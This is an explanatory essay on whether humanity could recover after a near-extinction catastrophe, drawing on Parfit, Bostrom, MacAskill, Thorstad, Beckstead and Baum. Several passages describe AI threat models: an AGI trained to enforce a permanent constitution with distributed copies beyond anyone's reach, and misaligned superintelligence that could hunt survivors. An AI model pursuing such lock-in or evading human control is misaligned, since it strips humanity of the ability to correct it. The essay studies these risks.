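# Rebuilding After Near-Extinction: Utopia, Dystopia and Advanced AI

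## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Moral philosophers and researchers who study threats to all of humanity ask whether the survivors of a near-extinction, an event that kills most of the world's population, could build a good future, perhaps a better one than humanity lost. They also ask how advanced artificial intelligence changes the survivors' prospects. In a 1951 essay quoted in Ben Garfinkel's *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes before the end of the century: the end of human life, a "reversion to barbarism" after an enormous loss of population, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. Later writers have mostly asked what would come after the barbarism, which Russell's list doesn't cover.

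In a hypothetical case, two powerful states are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Each believes that whoever finishes first will dominate the other for good. The state that is a few months behind bombs its rival's data centres. The rival retaliates with nuclear weapons, the war spreads, and soot from burning cities cools the planet enough to ruin several harvests. Five years later, about 800 million people are alive, down from more than eight billion, and most of them farm. The chip factories, power grids and AI models are gone, and so are nearly all the people who knew how to make them.

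What would have to be true for these people's descendants to live well? They would have to survive the years of hunger and keep having children. They would have to progress from farming by hand to generating electricity again, although their ancestors had already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. Whoever held power would have to be tolerable, or become so. After some centuries, when they could build data centres again, they would face advanced AI, the technology their ancestors went to war over.

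### Four questions

That list contains four separate questions: whether people survive, whether they regain technology, whether they regain good values and institutions, and whether the resulting future is good over the long run.

People often treat these questions as one, because someone who says that humanity "would recover" may be answering any of the last three. But the answers can differ. The survivors' descendants might rebuild railways, antibiotics and computers under governments that keep slaves. They might instead build decent, peaceful villages but never develop tools more advanced than the plough, which would leave them with few defences against disease or an asteroid. Or they might have both advanced technology and decent government for six hundred years, and then build an AI that they cannot control.

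An example with made-up figures shows how much the last two questions can matter. Suppose someone gives survival a 99 per cent chance, regaining technology 95 per cent if people survive, good values and institutions 60 per cent if both of those happen, and a good long run 70 per cent if all the rest goes well. The first two figures multiply to about 94 per cent, and all four to just under 40 per cent. This calculation leaves out some routes to a good future, since a rebuilt world with bad values might improve later. The result should be compared with humanity's chance of a good future without the war, which may not have been high either, rather than with 100 per cent.

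*Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill's essay series for the research organisation Forethought, draws a similar distinction between avoiding catastrophes such as extinction ("Surviving") and making the future better ("Flourishing"). A near-extinction catastrophe fits this division awkwardly, because humanity might survive it but flourish far less afterwards.

The fourth question also involves a philosophical dispute. How good a future is depends partly on how one counts the people in it, as Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). If the goodness of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, then early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents so many lives. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Those who think relieving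 suffering matters far more than promoting happiness have less reason to think extinction bad at all. Even so, Greaves notes, people who hold such views are likely to see a permanent worldwide tyranny as among the gravest catastrophes.

### Survivable and existential catastrophes

Greaves uses *extinction* to mean the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Greaves specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Greaves refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than *Homo sapiens* because nothing terrible would have happened if our species slowly evolved into something else that was just as intelligent and just as capable of happiness.

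A *near-extinction catastrophe* kills most people on Earth but leaves enough alive for humanity to continue. *Collapse* is the loss of the states, industry and trade on which a society depends. The two would often happen together, as in the war above, though a pandemic might kill most people in every country and still leave a few governments working. *Recovery* means regaining roughly today's technology. It does not include regaining today's values and institutions, which might happen earlier, later or never.

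An *existential catastrophe* is the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Three are defined in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. The war could lead to any of the four.

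In *human extinction*, the survivors are too few and too scattered, and the last of them die within some generations. In *permanent stagnation*, people survive but never reach technological maturity. They might farm by hand for as long as the Earth can support them, repeatedly rise and collapse, or stop permanently at an intermediate level of technology. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismal and irreparable. The first state to rebuild superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in servitude for ever. In Bostrom's own example, machines replace human beings and carry on a busy civilisation, but nobody built them to be conscious, so there is no one to enjoy it. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. The rebuilt world might govern its AI wisely for three centuries before a war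 over distant settlements destroys everything.

Recovery does not protect against the last two classes. It is a precondition for them, because both require technological maturity, which a society of hand farmers cannot reach. A people that regains today's technology has shown that its collapse was not permanent, though it might still stagnate later, at today's level or a little above. It has also returned to the point where it can build the machines that make flawed realisation possible. Some philosophers call the added danger of passing through this point a second time Sisyphus risk.

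Under one definition in Greaves's survey, the war was an existential catastrophe if it actually caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The survivors cannot know whether it was one in this sense, because that depends on how things turn out. Greaves makes the same point about a worldwide dictatorship. Someone writing soon after the takeover could not rule out that it would fall.

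The alternative is to judge the event by how far it lowers the *expected value* of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability at the time. Suppose the chance of a good long-run future was 60 per cent before the war and is 30 per cent after it, and every other outcome is worth nothing. Then the war has done half the damage that extinction would have done, even if the survivors' descendants go on to thrive. Bostrom's word "potential" is ambiguous here. If humanity's potential is whatever remains physically possible, hardly anything short of extinction destroys it. Greaves suggests that "potential" is best understood as equivalent to expected value, though she grants that the argument is not conclusive. Two people could therefore agree about everything the survivors face and still disagree about whether to call the war existential.

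### Utopia and dystopia

A *utopia* is an imagined society much better than any that has existed. The English lawyer and scholar Thomas More coined the word as a pun for the title of *Utopia* (1516), a traveller's account of an ideal island commonwealth. He built it from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place". His earlier title was *Nusquama*, from the Latin for "nowhere" (CTMS Publishers, *Notes and Commentary on Utopia*, 2023). The first syllable of "utopia" also sounds like the Greek *eu*, "good". A short poem at the front of the early editions, which The Open Utopia reprints as *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*, makes this second meaning explicit and gives the island's proper name as "Eutopie", a place of happiness. More may have written the poem, but nobody knows for certain. The French humanist Guillaume Budé called the island Udepotia, which CTMS Publishers translate as "Neverness",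 in a letter printed with the book.

A *dystopia* is an imagined society much worse than the author's own. John Stuart Mill used the word in the House of Commons in 1868, in a speech that the reference publisher EBSCO quotes. Mill said his opponents favoured something "too bad to be practicable", so it was too kind to call them "Utopians", a
word that implies their ideas were too good to be practicable.

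Scholars of the genre do not treat "utopia" and "dystopia" as simple opposites. Lyman Tower Sargent, in *Themes in Utopian Fiction in English Before Wells* (1976), made "utopia" the general term for fiction that describes a non-existent society in some detail, with the good place (eutopia) and the bad place (dystopia) as varieties of it. Under Sargent's definition of dystopia, from which *Theses on Dystopia* starts, the author must intend the reader to see the imagined society as "considerably worse than the society in which that reader lived". The standard therefore depends on the reader's own society. A village with clean water, a school and no electricity might look like a dystopia to someone who remembers the world before the war, and rather like a utopia to that person's grandchild.

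An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, but a utopia or dystopia can last any length of time. A dreadful regime that falls after forty years is a dystopia to those who live under it, but by itself it destroys little of humanity's potential. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever end it.

### Alignment, superintelligence and lock-in

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. It is difficult because engineers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their aims as instructions, and cannot yet tell with confidence what a trained system will pursue in circumstances that its training did not include. Alignment does not guarantee a good result, since an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is also aligned. Solving alignment and having good values are therefore separate tasks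 for the survivors' descendants.

Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as a *superintelligence*. The definition above requires AI far beyond the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use a wider definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill of September 2026 that has not become law. Theirs also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On either definition, the worry is that people may not be able to stop a superintelligence or whoever commands it.

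*Lock-in* happens when something, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, could make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible for the first time. By their definition, how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run is an open question before lock-in, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because rulers who could change a society at any time but never will have locked it in just as firmly.

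MacAskill describes one way to do it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, whose robots and software obey only the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no single accident can destroy them all. It periodically starts up an original copy to check that newer versions still have the same goal. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died and their heirs wanted other things, and this arrangement avoids both problems. A regime that can design the minds of its future citizens can also make them approve of it, so it would not have to hold down a resentful population.

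A locked-in constitution might be good, but that would depend on who wrote it and when. If the first people to rebuild advanced AI were the generals of a hungry, frightened state, their values could remain in force even after people changed their minds.

### The three main views

One view is that survivors could in time recover almost everything, so a catastrophe that spares enough people does far less long-run harm than extinction would. This view owes much to Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Opponents hold that a survivable catastrophe still damages the long-run trajectory, the course of civilisation over thousands of years or more, because the rebuilt world might have worse values or might not get through the dangers of advanced technology a second time. Others believe that collapse, though horrific, can end an unjust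 or self-destructive order and make room for a better society.

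## The view that survivors could recover almost everything

Derek Parfit (1984) set out his comparison on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, a long book about rationality, personal identity and what people owe to future generations. He asks the reader to compare three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

Each of the three outcomes is worse than the one before it. Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, and the Prindle Institute (2022) reports that a later study found they do. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

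Parfit's reason is that the first war's survivors are the possible ancestors of everyone who comes later. With today's population, that war would kill about eight billion people and the second only some 80 million more, so his claim looks wrong if one counts only the dead. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, Parfit writes, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

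Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would object to losing so much of it. The other group sees little value in the sum of happiness itself and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would object because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

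Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the first war recovering, but he does not argue that they would. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 if there is peace and 0 if everyone dies. If the first war leaves a future worth 95, the loss from the war is 5 and the further loss if the survivors die is 95, so the second difference is nineteen times the first. If the war leaves a future worth 60, the second difference is only one and a half times the first. If it leaves a future worth less than 50, the first difference is greater, as the majority whom Parfit wanted to correct believed.

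### Why Bostrom puts existential catastrophe first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a general ranking of dangers, based on how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal, but the theft is "endurable" and the crash is "terminal". A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be endurable in this sense, since humanity could recover from it. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

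Bostrom then considered disasters that humanity has already survived, including the Black Death, smallpox, AIDS and both world wars. He wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not much changed the total amount of human happiness or suffering, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

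In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he extended the thought to the breakdown of global civilisation. He wrote that, if people could recover from it, this would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". His examples included an all-out war between Russia and the United States, and a pandemic that killed everyone it infected, perhaps 95 per cent of humanity, but missed some groups who had quarantined themselves in time.

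Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 (ten million billion) more human lives of normal length. This is his most cautious estimate, because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Even on that estimate, cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives on average.

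By the same reckoning, eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of the lives at stake, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be a greater loss. A slow recovery might also be a greater loss than the deaths, because few people would be alive during it, but ten thousand years of recovery would take up only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years available.

Bostrom concludes that people who want to benefit humankind as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb *maxipok* and grants that morality has other aims.

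Collapse still matters under maxipok, since Bostrom counts a permanent one as existential. But he thinks people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse, so he asks anyone who predicts a permanent one to explain what would prevent recovery. He also doubts that collapse and recovery would repeat forever. The cause would have to be strong enough to wreck civilisation every time, yet too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to strike again whenever people reached a certain level, whatever they had learned from the previous collapse. The more cycles there are, the more likely humanity is to either escape the pattern or die out.

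### MacAskill's estimate

William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even from very severe catastrophes. He estimates that if 99.9 per cent of people died, leaving eight million, the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's level of technology would be well over 95 per cent.

Eight million is a hundredth of the number who survived the imaginary war over superintelligence, but more than the roughly five million who, by Bostrom's figure, were alive ten thousand years ago. The descendants of those five million built computers, though they started without libraries, scrap steel, machines to take apart, or any way of knowing that such technology was possible. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would have some of these advantages, but they would lack easily extracted coal and oil.

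Some historical evidence is also encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans but did little to slow Europe's technological development. Hiroshima lost about 140,000 people to the atomic bomb and regained its earlier population within roughly a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and the Black Death killed only about a tenth of the world's population. No recorded disaster has killed anywhere near 99.9 per cent of humanity, so MacAskill's figure and the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimates on the same question are judgements about an unprecedented case.

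If a world that regained today's technology were as valuable as the world before the catastrophe, MacAskill's 95 per cent chance of recovery would make Parfit's second difference about nineteen times his first. Equal value is a big assumption, because MacAskill's estimate covers the recovery of technology but not of values or institutions.

### Thorstad's simple model

Even a complete recovery saves a vast future only if humanity can expect to last a long time afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions whether people who think existential risk is high are entitled to expect this. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. People who give such high estimates often also think that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

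Thorstad accepts his opponents' ethics for the sake of argument, including adding up value over all future time. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The model also treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

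The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future, *W*, is therefore

*W* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by (1 − *r*) produces the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves only that term, so *rW* = *v*(1 − *r*), and

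*W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the entire future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but does not change the risk in later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, *v*, plus a future worth *W*, which together equal *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever the size of the risk.

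Suppose a policy halves this century's risk from 20 per cent to 10. If humanity survives the century, the future after it is worth *v*/0.2, or 5*v*. Without the policy, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching that future, which gives it an expected value of 4*v*. With the policy, the chance is 90 per cent and the expected value is 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's worth of value. If the risk were 2 per cent and the policy cut it to 1, the future would be worth 50*v* and its expected value would rise from 49*v* to 49.5*v*, which is the same gain. A higher risk gives the policy more percentage points to remove, but it also shortens the future that the policy saves, and the two effects cancel exactly.

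Even a policy that eliminated all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of everything that happens to everyone in a hundred years. That is a great deal, but far less than the value of 10^16 lives.

Thorstad's model can be applied to Parfit's two wars, although Thorstad does not use it to compare extinction with a survivable catastrophe. Suppose that humanity needs three centuries to recover from the first war, that those centuries are worth nothing, and that the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century throughout. The future after the war is then worth 0.8³ × 4*v*, or about 2*v*. The war reduces the value of the future by about 2*v*, and killing the survivors would remove the remaining 2*v*, so the two differences are nearly equal. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, the war removes about 3*v* and killing the survivors removes 996*v*, which is the kind of result Parfit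 had in mind.

The first of these results depends on the survivors facing as much danger as people do now. If they faced none while they had no laboratories or missiles, the three centuries would only delay the same future, and in this model delay does not reduce its value. Parfit's second difference would then again be much larger than the first, although the future at stake would still be worth only four centuries.

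### Why astronomical stakes need a safer future

*High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the argument, also considers several ways that reducing risk might still have astronomical value. One is that centuries become more valuable as populations grow and people live longer and better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 50*v* when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the distance, the figures are 4.5*v* and nearly 50,000*v*. Growth therefore makes the stakes enormous only for people who think the risk is already low. Permanent reductions in risk do not help a pessimist much either. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by nine-tenths in every future century would be worth 45*v*, and it is hard to think of a policy that could do that.

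Thorstad thinks the most promising rescue is the idea of a *time of perils*, a period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. The idea is usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets discover dangerous technologies, and that some learn to limit them and survive. In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level.

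Nearly all of the astronomical value is then the product of three things: the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*; the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1); and the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad's full formula gives the following values for a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
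|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The policy is worth a lot only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Even 160 centuries is a small part of Parfit's billion years, or ten million centuries. To have a good chance of lasting that long, humanity would need the later risk to be about one in ten million per century or lower.

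Bostrom gives some reasons to expect risk to fall greatly once humanity has safely reached technological maturity. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone if people had settled on many. Few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. A mature civilisation would also be superintelligent, or have superintelligent machines to advise it, and so would be better at foreseeing dangers. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) quotes Ord, who argues that today's level of risk is unsustainable and therefore unlikely to last more than a few centuries. But extinction would also end the dangerous period, so Ord's argument doesn't show that safety will follow.

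Thorstad concluded in 2022 that the time-of-perils hypothesis is probably false. People who want to give priority to existential risk can reply that the hypothesis would have to be very unlikely to undermine their case. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity faces two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, that chance alone makes the policy worth 16*v*, which is 160 times its value in the simple model. Nobody has evidence about the distant future that could justify much confidence in the hypothesis or against it.

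Some reasons for regretting extinction don't depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. Mogensen describes philosophers who hold that people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. On this view, the death of the last survivors would be a special loss even if their descendants would have lasted only four more centuries. But the view also makes the first war look worse, because killing 99 per cent of people would destroy many languages, religions and works of art that later progress could not bring back.

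Mogensen also points out that the future might not be good. Parfit wrote in 2011 only that our descendants "might" make it very good. The philosopher David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and others argue that humans inflict so much suffering on animals that human extinction might be desirable. If the future would be bad on balance, a longer one would be worse, so recovery would add to the harm.

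### Whether the view makes billions of deaths look minor

One moral objection is that this view treats billions of deaths as minor. Some readers have found Bostrom's phrase about ripples callous. His list of ripples includes the Second World War, and therefore the Holocaust. The phrase "a small misstep for mankind" is also a strange way to describe an event that kills nearly everyone.

The usual reply is that the view ranks outcomes without excusing harm. Someone can think that murdering a hundred people is worse than murdering ninety-nine without excusing the ninety-nine murders. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom says explicitly that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious. In *The Future of Humanity*, right after the remark about the misstep, he adds that perhaps people should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

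Mogensen makes the philosophical point behind this reply, that a theory of which outcomes are better bears on what people ought to do but need not settle it. Someone can agree with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and also believe that nobody may start such a war, even to make extinction slightly less likely. Only a strict consequentialist, who thinks the rightness of an act depends entirely on its results, cannot hold both views.

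This answers the charge that the view condones killing, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint about priorities, because Bostrom means his ranking to guide how people spend money and effort. He writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Someone who acted on this would let a billion identifiable people die for a minute change in a probability that nobody can measure. Thorstad's model weakens the case for doing so even if one accepts Bostrom's ethics, because the case requires a very long and very safe future.

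In practice the choice would seldom be so stark, because nobody can know beforehand that a war will kill only 99 per cent of people. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a danger counts as existential as long as people cannot be sure that it isn't. If an all-out nuclear war had even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, removing that chance would be worth as much as saving 10^14 lives on his cautious estimate, which is more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. His view therefore gives governments an overwhelming reason to prevent such a war, but very little of that reason comes from the eight billion people it would be expected to kill.

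## The view that a survivable catastrophe still damages the long run

Someone can care most about the long-run future, as Bostrom does, and still doubt that extinction is the only serious threat to it. In 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was working on disasters that would leave most people alive as well as on those that might kill everyone. Beckstead (2015) explained why in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*. He assumed for the sake of argument that what matters most is whether civilisation eventually realises much of its potential, and argued that a survivable catastrophe could prevent this.

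Beckstead sorts catastrophes by how many people they kill. A *level 1 event* is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions, and a *level 2 event* kills everyone. He avoids the word "existential" because a level 1 event would also be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered, and he is asking whether that could happen. People with a "level 2 focus" work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. Beckstead found this attitude among many effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He defends a "dual focus" on both kinds of event.

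His argument multiplies two probabilities, though he gives no figures for them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a level 1 event, a 5 per cent chance that civilisation would never fully recover from it, and no value in a future without full recovery. The expected loss is then 0.5 per cent of the value of the future, the same as from a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction.

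Parfit could still be right about his two wars. In this example extinction is twenty times as bad as a level 1 event, and the expected losses are equal only because the level 1 event is twenty times as likely. If an incomplete recovery destroyed half the value of the future instead of all of it, the expected loss from a level 1 event would fall to 0.25 per cent. Equal expected losses also would not necessarily justify equal spending, since one danger may be much cheaper to reduce than the other.

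Beckstead thinks most people with a level 2 focus would agree that survivable catastrophes are far more likely than extinction. There are many ways a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, but very few would kill everyone. He thinks AI may be an exception, and quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in well-stocked bunkers would survive most catastrophes, but that superintelligent machines could look for them. Beckstead therefore left AI out of his comparison. For other dangers, the disagreement is mostly about the second probability, the 5 per cent in the example.

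### Why recovery is uncertain

Over the last few centuries, incomes grew as they never had before, democracy and religious tolerance spread, slavery became illegal, women gained rights, and violence per person fell to the lowest level in human history. Beckstead knows of no other period with comparable progress.

There is little agreement about what caused industrialisation. Of two historians Beckstead consulted, David Christian thought some of its very general features were practically inevitable, while Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. Beckstead guesses that scholars agree even less about the causes of social progress.

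Past disasters don't show how robust this progress is. By the estimates Beckstead cites, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most about 5 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed far more, 17 to 45 per cent of humanity by his range, though other estimates put it at a tenth. But it struck before the period of rapid progress, so it could hardly have interrupted that progress.

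Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is growing a sapling with little experience or knowledge of how saplings grow, and who wants it to become a great redwood. If somebody cut off 40 per cent of its branches, or left it without water for 20 per cent longer than ever before, the owner might know that it would live but would struggle to feel confident that it would still grow as tall.

The analogy is a good reason not to put the chance of lasting damage at zero, but we can't use it to estimate that chance. Pruning sometimes helps a tree, and we know so little about what causes progress that a lasting improvement is equally hard to rule out. The argument is much stronger for some level 1 events than for others. Two hundred million deaths would be about 2.5 per cent of the people now alive, similar to the share killed in the Second World War. Progress continued afterwards, though Beckstead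 notes that the war might have ended worse. The imaginary war over superintelligence, which killed about nine people in ten, is far outside the historical record.

### How the damage could happen

Beckstead also describes some particular ways in which a level 1 event could ruin the long-run future, several of which he calls very speculative.

Science may depend on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that experienced researchers pass on by working with their students and cannot fully write down. It also needs inventors who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support both. Beckstead believes the most innovative science happens in fairly few places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest might stop scientific progress for decades or longer.

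Such a stall would be risky because people can keep using dangerous technology after they stop inventing things. A weakened world might still have biological weapons, for instance, but make no progress on vaccines. If the risk of a further, fatal catastrophe were 0.2 per cent a year, a fifty-year stall would add nearly 10 percentage points to the total risk. People might also burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement, or an authoritarian regime might take over and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. If scientific culture never returned, stagnation would be permanent, and humanity might never settle other planets.

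Social progress could stall or reverse too. Some societies reinforce openness, toleration and equality, but others might reinforce very different values just as effectively. The world may become easier for one culture to dominate as it becomes more connected. Humanity could then reach technological maturity and settle the stars with a culture that made most lives much worse than they might have been.

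If the catastrophe harmed open societies most, an authoritarian state might gain the kind of influence the United States had when Beckstead wrote. Wars between states might also become more common again. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. A similar programme with better biology, in a more violent world, might cause a level 2 event.

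Beckstead's last mechanism is an irreversible technological mistake. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be a greater danger if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists built it in an open society. He makes the same point about geoengineering and human genetic enhancement. In 2015 he considered conditions favourable by historical standards, so he expected most large disruptions to make them worse.

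These possibilities partly exclude one another. A society that never regains science cannot build a misaligned superintelligence, and a regime that suppresses research also delays new weapons. The total risk is therefore smaller than the sum of the estimates for each mechanism. Even so, a few small chances could easily add up to Beckstead's "some (highly uncertain) probability" that civilisation would not fully recover, though he guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not.

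### Where survivors might end up

In a 2013 paper, Timothy Maher and Seth Baum complained that few researchers had studied what would happen to the survivors. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* summarises the paper. Baum returned to the subject six years later with thirteen co-authors.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, distinguish four classes of trajectory:

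- In a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future.
- In a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm.
- In a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical breakthroughs, perhaps in AI or biotechnology, put it on a fundamentally different course.
- In an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth.

A civilisation can follow more than one of these trajectories in turn. For example, the survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild industry, develop advanced AI and then settle other planets. Baum and colleagues think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last, because technology is already changing society quickly and the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. So a catastrophe should be compared with the other futures humanity might have had, including later catastrophes and great expansion, and only rarely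 with today's world continuing indefinitely.

Survivors first need to be numerous enough to last for many generations, and estimates of the minimum range from about 150 people to 40,000. They also have to live close enough together to have children, so a thousand people might survive in one valley but die out if split among fifty distant bunkers. A very small group on a remote island might last for centuries but is unlikely to last for many thousands of years.

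Baum and colleagues expect larger groups of survivors to keep farming or take it up again, with only a small chance that agriculture never returns. They are much less confident about industry, and think survivors who lose it are about as likely to regain it as never to do so. They drew their probability curves by hand to show that the estimates were tentative.

MacAskill is far more optimistic, putting the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources and just under 90 per cent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. If Baum and colleagues are right, a collapse of industry is much worse than the average level 1 event in the earlier example. If the odds of recovery were even and a future without industry had no value, a 1 per cent chance of such a collapse would be as bad as a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction.

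Baum and colleagues also argue that a delay can do lasting harm even if recovery is certain. Suppose civilisation doubles in size at regular intervals and a catastrophe sets it back by *n* doublings. At time *t*, measured in doublings, its size is 2^(*t* − *n*) instead of 2^*t*. If growth stops at a fixed size, for example once people have settled every planet they can reach, the delayed civilisation reaches the same size later. But if growth stops at a fixed date, it stays smaller for good, and a setback of ten doublings would leave it less than a thousandth of the size it would have been. A fixed date is possible because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

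However, exponential growth could not continue for long in space. Baum and colleagues point out that a civilisation spreading in every direction at a constant speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of the time since it set out. If it had a billion years to expand, leaving ten thousand years late would reduce its final volume by only about 0.003 per cent. Delay is therefore a weak reason to think that survivable catastrophes matter in the long run, unless it also exposes people to further dangers. A stronger reason is that survivors might never rebuild.

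Baum and colleagues conclude that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than large survivable ones. They reach this conclusion by assuming, for illustration, that all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, a view some of them reject.

### Counting the whole loss

Even a good estimate of the chance of recovery leaves out part of the damage, because a rebuilt civilisation might be less likely to succeed than the one that collapsed. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on an online forum for effective altruists, Arepo (2025) proposes measuring the whole fall in the probability of eventual *flourishing*, defined as humanity living around many stars for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. Arepo defines *recovery* as regaining enough technology for a civilisation to cause its own collapse, which is roughly the level of 1945. A civilisation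 that has recovered in this sense is therefore only at the start of the time of perils.

Let *F* stand for flourishing, *C* for a catastrophe and *R* for recovery. If flourishing requires recovery, then

P(*F* | *C*) = P(*R* | *C*) × P(*F* | *C* and *R*).

The vertical bar means "given". Arepo found a fair amount of research on the first factor and almost none on the second. The loss from the catastrophe, as a share of the loss from extinction, is

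[P(*F*) − P(*F* | *C*)] / P(*F*).

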